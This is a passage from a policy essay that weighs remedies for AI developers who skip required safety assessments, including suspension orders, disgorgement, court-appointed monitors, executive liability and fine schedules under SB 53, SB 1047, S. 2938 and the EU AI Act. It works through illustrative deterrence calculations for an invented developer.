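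The main objection to orders to stop is the harm done by stopping a useful model by mistake. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Their first paper, in 2023, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. Their later paper, with a larger sample, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A longer ban on a model that companies had built into their products would probably do more damage, and today's models do far more work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

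Suppose the invented developer's model is worth $10 million a day to the developer and its users together. Suspending it for the 20 days an assessment takes would cost them $200 million. If the feared disaster would cause $500 billion in harm, the suspension is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 2,500. The authority may have little idea whether the risk is that high, because the developer has not done the assessment.

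Courts usually make a private plaintiff put up money to cover the losses from a mistaken injunction, but governments are generally exempt, so a quick appeal is important. The authority can also limit the damage by suspending only the dangerous function, or by blocking new customers while existing ones continue. Developers sometimes adopt such limits voluntarily. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and it released the model within weeks.

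### Surrender of profits

Disgorgement takes away what the violator gained. Germany fined Volkswagen €1 billion, of which €995 million recovered the company's gain and €5 million was punishment. The remedy suits a company whose profit is large and easy to trace.

Disgorgement alone, like a fine equal to the gain, deters too little because some violators are never caught, so it needs to be combined with a further fine.

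Proving the profit is also difficult. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the Unfair Competition Law allowed courts to return money to its owners but not to take other profits. A 2023 statute lets the Attorney General seek those other profits too. But in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them, so the state might have to show how much later OpenAI would have released its products if it had tested them safely, and how much it earned by releasing them sooner. The EPA never found a formula for this kind of calculation.

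EPIC (2024), a privacy research centre in Washington, asked the FTC to seek the deletion of improperly obtained data and AI models. The FTC had already made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures. Deletion makes sense when the training was unlawful, but when the violation is a missing assessment, it would destroy a $500 million model that may be safe.

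### Outside monitors

A monitor is an independent expert who checks whether a company obeys an order and reports to the court or authority. Monitors are useful when outsiders cannot see whether a company is complying, as with OpenAI's internal testing. A fine gives the company a reason to comply, but the authority still has to find out whether it has.

How well monitoring works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the monitor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant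 complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation it allowed after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They learned a lot about what the agents did but little about the company's decisions, which are central to California's case. A court-appointed monitor could have asked about both the agents' actions and the company's decisions.

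Companies object to monitors because of the expense and the risk of leaks. When a court appointed a monitor for Apple after an antitrust case over e-books, the first bill was $138,432 for two weeks' work, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Leaks are the more serious concern, since a monitor might see model weights or unpublished research, so a court should restrict what the monitor can copy and publish. Monitors can also miss violations. HSBC had one for five years after admitting to failures in its money-laundering controls, and during that time the bank handled payments for a Ponzi scheme.

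### Liability and lost pay for executives

The managers who choose a release date bear almost none of the company's fine, but personal liability can penalise them directly. An authority can sue them, ban them from senior posts or make the company take back their bonuses. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. PPC Land reports that Florida is seeking an injunction, damages and disgorgement. California's suit names only two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants.

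Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century banks. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers who were personally liable for some of their banks' losses. New marriage laws shielded a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The bankers had not chosen the laws, which makes it more likely that liability caused the difference. But they ran small banks and could see their risks much better than an executive can see the risks in a large AI company.

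The Wells Fargo case shows that companies can recover large sums from executives. After the fake accounts scandal, the bank's board took back about $69 million in pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and in 2020 a regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking. Both actions came years after the misconduct began. A company could act faster by withholding launch bonuses until an assessor confirms that the required assessment is complete.

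The main objection is that liability may fall on the wrong person or make managers too cautious. Responsibility for a release is often spread across several teams, and a chief executive can blame a subordinate. Managers who fear personal ruin may delay safe models or avoid asking for risk reports that could incriminate them. Companies may also reimburse executives or insure them, which weakens the deterrent.

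A law can reduce these problems by requiring one named executive to certify each assessment before release. That person would be liable for knowingly signing a false certificate or releasing a model without one, but not for an honest misjudgement of the risk. The law would also bar the company from reimbursing the penalty. If the executive in the earlier example stood to lose a $5 million bonus and pay a $5 million fine, a 50% chance of being caught would be just enough to cancel the reward for skipping the assessment.

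## One violation priced under each kind of fine

The hypothetical developer gains $200 million from its 100-day violation and has a 50% chance of paying a fine, so the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter it. Under existing and proposed penalty schedules, the fine for the same missing assessment would range from $1 million to $600 million.

Comparing them takes several assumptions, most of which make the fines look stronger than they are:

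- One euro equals one dollar.
- Every schedule applies to this violation. In fact S. 2938 is only a bill, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the 5% daily rate comes from EU laws on large platforms.
- The authority imposes the full maximum, or exactly the minimum under S. 2938.
- Daily fines count all 100 days.
- The developer's revenue was also $20 billion in the year the law uses, and its training compute would have cost $500 million at cloud prices.
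- The chance of paying is 50% however long the violation lasts.
- The developer pays at once, gets no discount or tax deduction, and loses no customers.

| Penalty schedule | Fine | Expected penalty | Chance of paying above which it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 | None |
| SB 53, twelve violations | $12 million | $6 million | None |
| SB 1047, 10% of compute cost | $50 million | $25 million | None |
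| S. 2938, minimum of $1 million a day | $100 million | $50 million | None |
| SB 1047, 30% of compute cost | $150 million | $75 million | None |
| 5% of average daily revenue | $274 million | $137 million | 73% |
| AI Act, 3% of yearly revenue | $600 million | $300 million | 33% |

Only the AI Act's fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover passes the test, and only if the Commission imposes more than two thirds of the maximum and the violation ends within 150 days.

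The first five fines are smaller than the gain, so they would fail even if every violator paid. Better detection cannot rescue them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of test to India's data protection law and gets the opposite result. In its illustrative example, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting its safeguards, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and 1 billion in reputational damage. Compliance is cheaper if the chance of a breach that leads to punishment exceeds 2.9%. The book concludes that India's fines are large enough and that the regulator's ability to detect violations limits deterrence.

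The two results differ partly because the Indian company gains only the money it saves by not complying. If the invented developer could have finished its assessment without delaying the release, its gain would be the $7.5 million after tax that it saved by skipping the assessment, and any fine above $15 million would deter it. The fines under S. 2938 and both versions of the compute formula would be large enough, but the fines for twelve SB 53 violations would fall just short. Whether a fine deters the developer therefore depends largely on whether compliance would have delayed the release.

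The EU's antitrust method produces a fine of $400 million, the break-even amount, if the model earns $1 billion a year in the EU and officials round 100 days up to half a year. A European Commission factsheet (2021) describes counting years and months instead, and counting three months would reduce the fine to $325 million.

### The same fines after notice

In this example, the developer is certain to pay the fine once it has received notice. It must then decide whether to continue the violation for another day, which would earn it $2 million.

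| Penalty schedule | Added fine for one more day | Developer's profit from that day |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any number of violations already counted | $0 | $2 million |
| SB 1047, either percentage | $0 | $2 million |
| AI Act, if the fine is already at 3% | $0 | $2 million |
| S. 2938 minimum | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% of average daily revenue | $2.74 million | Loss of $740,000 |

The 3% fine was the only one large enough to discourage the violation at the start, but once the violation is under way, it gives the developer no reason to stop. Only the 5% daily rate now gives the developer a reason to stop, though it was too small to discourage the violation at the start.

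The 5% rate also works less well in practice than in the table. Under the Digital Markets Act (EUR-Lex), these payments start on a date the Commission sets in a decision. They are used to enforce orders and requests, so they could not have covered the first 100 days of a violation nobody had yet investigated. The Commission aims to decide whether a platform has broken the rules within 12 months of opening a case, and in 12 months this developer would earn $730 million.

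The Commission may also lower the final penalty once the company complies. If the developer expects a reduction of more than 27%, its expected daily penalty falls below $2 million and continuing the violation is profitable again.

### Changing one input at a time

The 3% fine passes the first test and the 5% daily rate passes the second, but neither result survives much change in the facts:

| Change | Fine needed at the start | Maximum AI Act fine | Days until the gain overtakes its expected value | Daily gain | 5% daily rate |
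|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over $400 million | $600 million | 150 | $2 million | $2.74 million |
| 20% chance of being caught | Over $1 billion | $600 million | 60 | $2 million | $2.74 million |
| Gain five times larger | Over $2 billion | $600 million | 30 | $10 million | $2.74 million |
| Revenue of $200 million, same gain | Over $400 million | $15 million | Under 4 | $2 million | $27,400 |

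**If the chance of being caught is only 20%**, every schedule in the first table fails. The AI Act's maximum would have to be above 5% of revenue instead of 3%. The test after notice does not change, because the authorities have already found the violation. Misjudging the chance of detection therefore matters much less for a daily fine than for a fixed one.

If the model earns $10 million a day, the developer profits from continuing the violation even under the 5% rate. Even the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would only cancel the gain.

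If the developer's annual revenue is $200 million, the gain equals a full year's sales, so it cannot come mainly from existing customers. It might come from sales growth since the previous year, or from investors who value the company more highly after a successful launch. The AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million applies, because 3% of revenue is only $6 million. The developer owes no penalty in California, because it is below the law's revenue threshold. The law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that grows from $200 million to $20 billion within a year would stay exempt until January.

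S. 2938 and the compute formula produce the same fines as before because neither depends on revenue. Those fines were already too low, but they are at least the same for a rich laboratory with no customers as for one with many.

### Combining the parts

No single schedule passes both tests, so a legislature would have to combine a large fixed sum with a daily fine. US hazardous-waste enforcement already works roughly this way. EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), named after the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, adds together a sum for the violation's seriousness, a sum for each further day and the violator's gain. Officials can adjust the first two for factors such as good faith, past violations and ability to pay.

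Under the policy's 2003 amounts, the invented developer would owe up to $27,500 for the first day of the most serious kind of violation and up to $5,500 for each of the other 99 days. That comes to $572,000, to which officials would add the $200 million gain. But the statute limits the penalty for each violation to $27,500 a day, so the developer could owe at most $2.75 million. Legislators set that limit for much smaller gains, which makes even a good formula of little use here.

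The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, follows a similar procedure, set out in *DEPP 6.5 Determining the appropriate level of financial penalty*. It first removes the gain, then adds a sum for seriousness, adjusts that sum for the circumstances and raises the total if it would not deter. For firms, the FCA can set the seriousness sum at one of five levels, up to 20% of relevant revenue. Any settlement discount does not apply to the recovered gain.

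Neither formula explicitly divides by the chance of being caught. An AI law should, but the adjustment is easy to get wrong when notice interrupts the violation.

Suppose notice arrives on day 40, when the developer has gained $80 million. An authority might divide this gain by the 50% chance of catching the developer and charge $160 million. If the developer is caught and stops, it loses $80 million overall. If it isn't caught, it continues for all 100 days and gains $200 million. On average, the violation still earns it $60 million.

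The fine has to cover the gain before notice and also outweigh the prospect of escaping:

**F > N + E × (1 − p) ÷ p**

N is the developer's gain before notice, E is its gain if nobody ever catches it, and p is the chance that it pays the fine. If notice arrives on day 40, the fine must exceed $80 million plus $200 million, or $280 million. If notice arrived on day 100, the fine would have to exceed $400 million, as before.

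A combined schedule could look like this:

| Part | Rule | For the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the gain | The formula above | $280 million |
| Hazard multiplier | 1.1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the model's danger | Doubles the recovery to $560 million |
| Daily fine after notice | 1.5 times the daily gain | $3 million a day |
| Increases for delay | The daily fine doubles on the 21st and 41st days after notice | $6 million a day, then $12 million |
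| Minimum | 60% of the model's compute cost, plus 0.6% a day after notice | $300 million, plus $3 million a day |

These numbers are illustrative. The developer gets the highest multiplier because it has no assessment to show that its model belongs in a lower band. Even the lowest multiplier is above 1, so that the fine exceeds the break-even amount. The daily rate is high enough to deter a developer that thinks it has a 30% chance of winning in court. The rate first doubles after 20 days because the assessment takes that long.

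The minimum fine is for developers with little revenue, whose gain from a violation may be hard to prove. Basing it on compute cost imposes a meaningful fine on a laboratory that spent $500 million on a model and has no customers, without ruining a university spin-off that spent $1 million.

If notice arrives on day 40, the developer's choices lead to these results:

| What the developer does after notice | Total gain | Total fine | Net result |
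|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the model at once | $80 million | $560 million | Loses $480 million |
| Keeps selling for the 20 days the assessment takes | $120 million | $620 million | Loses $500 million |
| Continues until day 100 | $200 million | $980 million | Loses $780 million |

The schedule passes both tests. The developer loses least by withdrawing the model at once. Before the violation begins, the developer has a 50% chance of gaining $200 million and a 50% chance of losing at least $480 million, for an average loss of at least $140 million.

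### Where the combined schedule is too weak

The fixed sum deters the violation only if the authority has the right facts. Suppose the authority assumes a 50% chance of catching the developer, but the real chance is 20%. The fine stays at $560 million, and the developer expects to gain $64 million from the violation. A fine of that size fails to deter whenever the real chance is below about 29%.

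If the authority correctly used 20%, the fixed sum would be $1.76 billion, or 8.8% of revenue. A court might well refuse to impose that much for one missing document. Spending more on detection would be safer than relying on so large a fine.

Underestimating the gain is worse. If the model earns $10 million a day but the authority assumes $2 million, the developer would have gained $400 million by day 40. It would continue the violation for another 40 days, until the increases for delay raised the daily fine to $12 million. By then it would have gained $800 million and owed $740 million, so it would still profit by $60 million despite being caught.

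The EPA policy partly remedies such mistakes. If officials are unsure how much a violator gained when they propose a penalty, they assume the higher figure and revise it if better information appears. An AI authority could likewise start from a high estimate and let the developer argue for a lower one with its own sales forecasts.

Settlement discounts can also reduce a fine below the amount needed to deter. If the authority copied the British rule and took 30% off everything except the $80 million already gained, the developer would still owe $416 million before any daily fines. But for a developer in the lowest hazard band, the fixed sum would fall from $308 million to about $240 million, which is below the $280 million needed. The lowest multiplier would have to be above 1.3 to prevent this.

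The developer with $200 million in revenue may be unable to pay its fixed sum of $560 million, which is almost three years' sales. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two rivals racing to build AI with general human-level abilities, suggests collecting the money in advance. A developer would post it before release and could lose it for releasing a system without independent safety certification. The loss must not depend on a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect the money after an existential one. In the model, the more money a developer stands to lose, the larger the prize it needs for early release to be worthwhile.

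A deposit is expensive for careful developers too. At a 10% cost of capital, setting aside $300 million for a year costs $30 million, less any interest the deposit earns. Requiring deposits only from developers that could not otherwise pay the fine would limit this cost, but smaller companies would bear it.

### Where it is too strong

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) explains that even an enormous fine does no harm if a company can be sure of avoiding it by obeying the rule. But a developer cannot be sure that a court will find its assessment adequate.

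Suppose a thorough assessment has a 5% chance of failing in court, and a thin one has a 50% chance but costs the developer $8 million less. A fine of about $18 million is enough to make the thorough assessment, which lowers the chance of being fined by 45 percentage points, cheaper overall. With a $560 million fine, the developer would also spend up to $28 million to eliminate the remaining 5% chance of being fined.

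Such a small fine is enough to induce the thorough assessment because doing better work also makes punishment less likely. The traditional formula, which divides the gain by the chance of being caught, ignores that effect. Craswell concludes that when worse violations are more likely to be punished, a single multiplier for all violators should usually be lower than this formula implies.

Excessive fines may also affect companies that use the models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a developer that sells access to other firms, which pay more for a safer model because it saves them money. In this analysis, audits and fines lead the developer to spend more on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which may slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether greater safety would justify slower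 adoption of a frontier model.

The combined schedule should therefore distinguish a missing assessment from an incomplete one. The EPA policy bases its seriousness sum on both the potential for harm and the extent of the deviation from the rule. Where the potential for harm is major, a minor deviation costs 55% to 60% as much as a major one. That reduction is too small for the AI example, where the fine needs to be $18 million for the thorough assessment and hundreds of millions for the missing one.

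If a developer published an assessment in good faith, the authority could drop the fixed sum and charge only the $3 million daily fine, starting 20 days after notice. The developer would pay nothing for an honest mistake it corrected in time, but would lose $1 million for each day it kept selling the model after the deadline.
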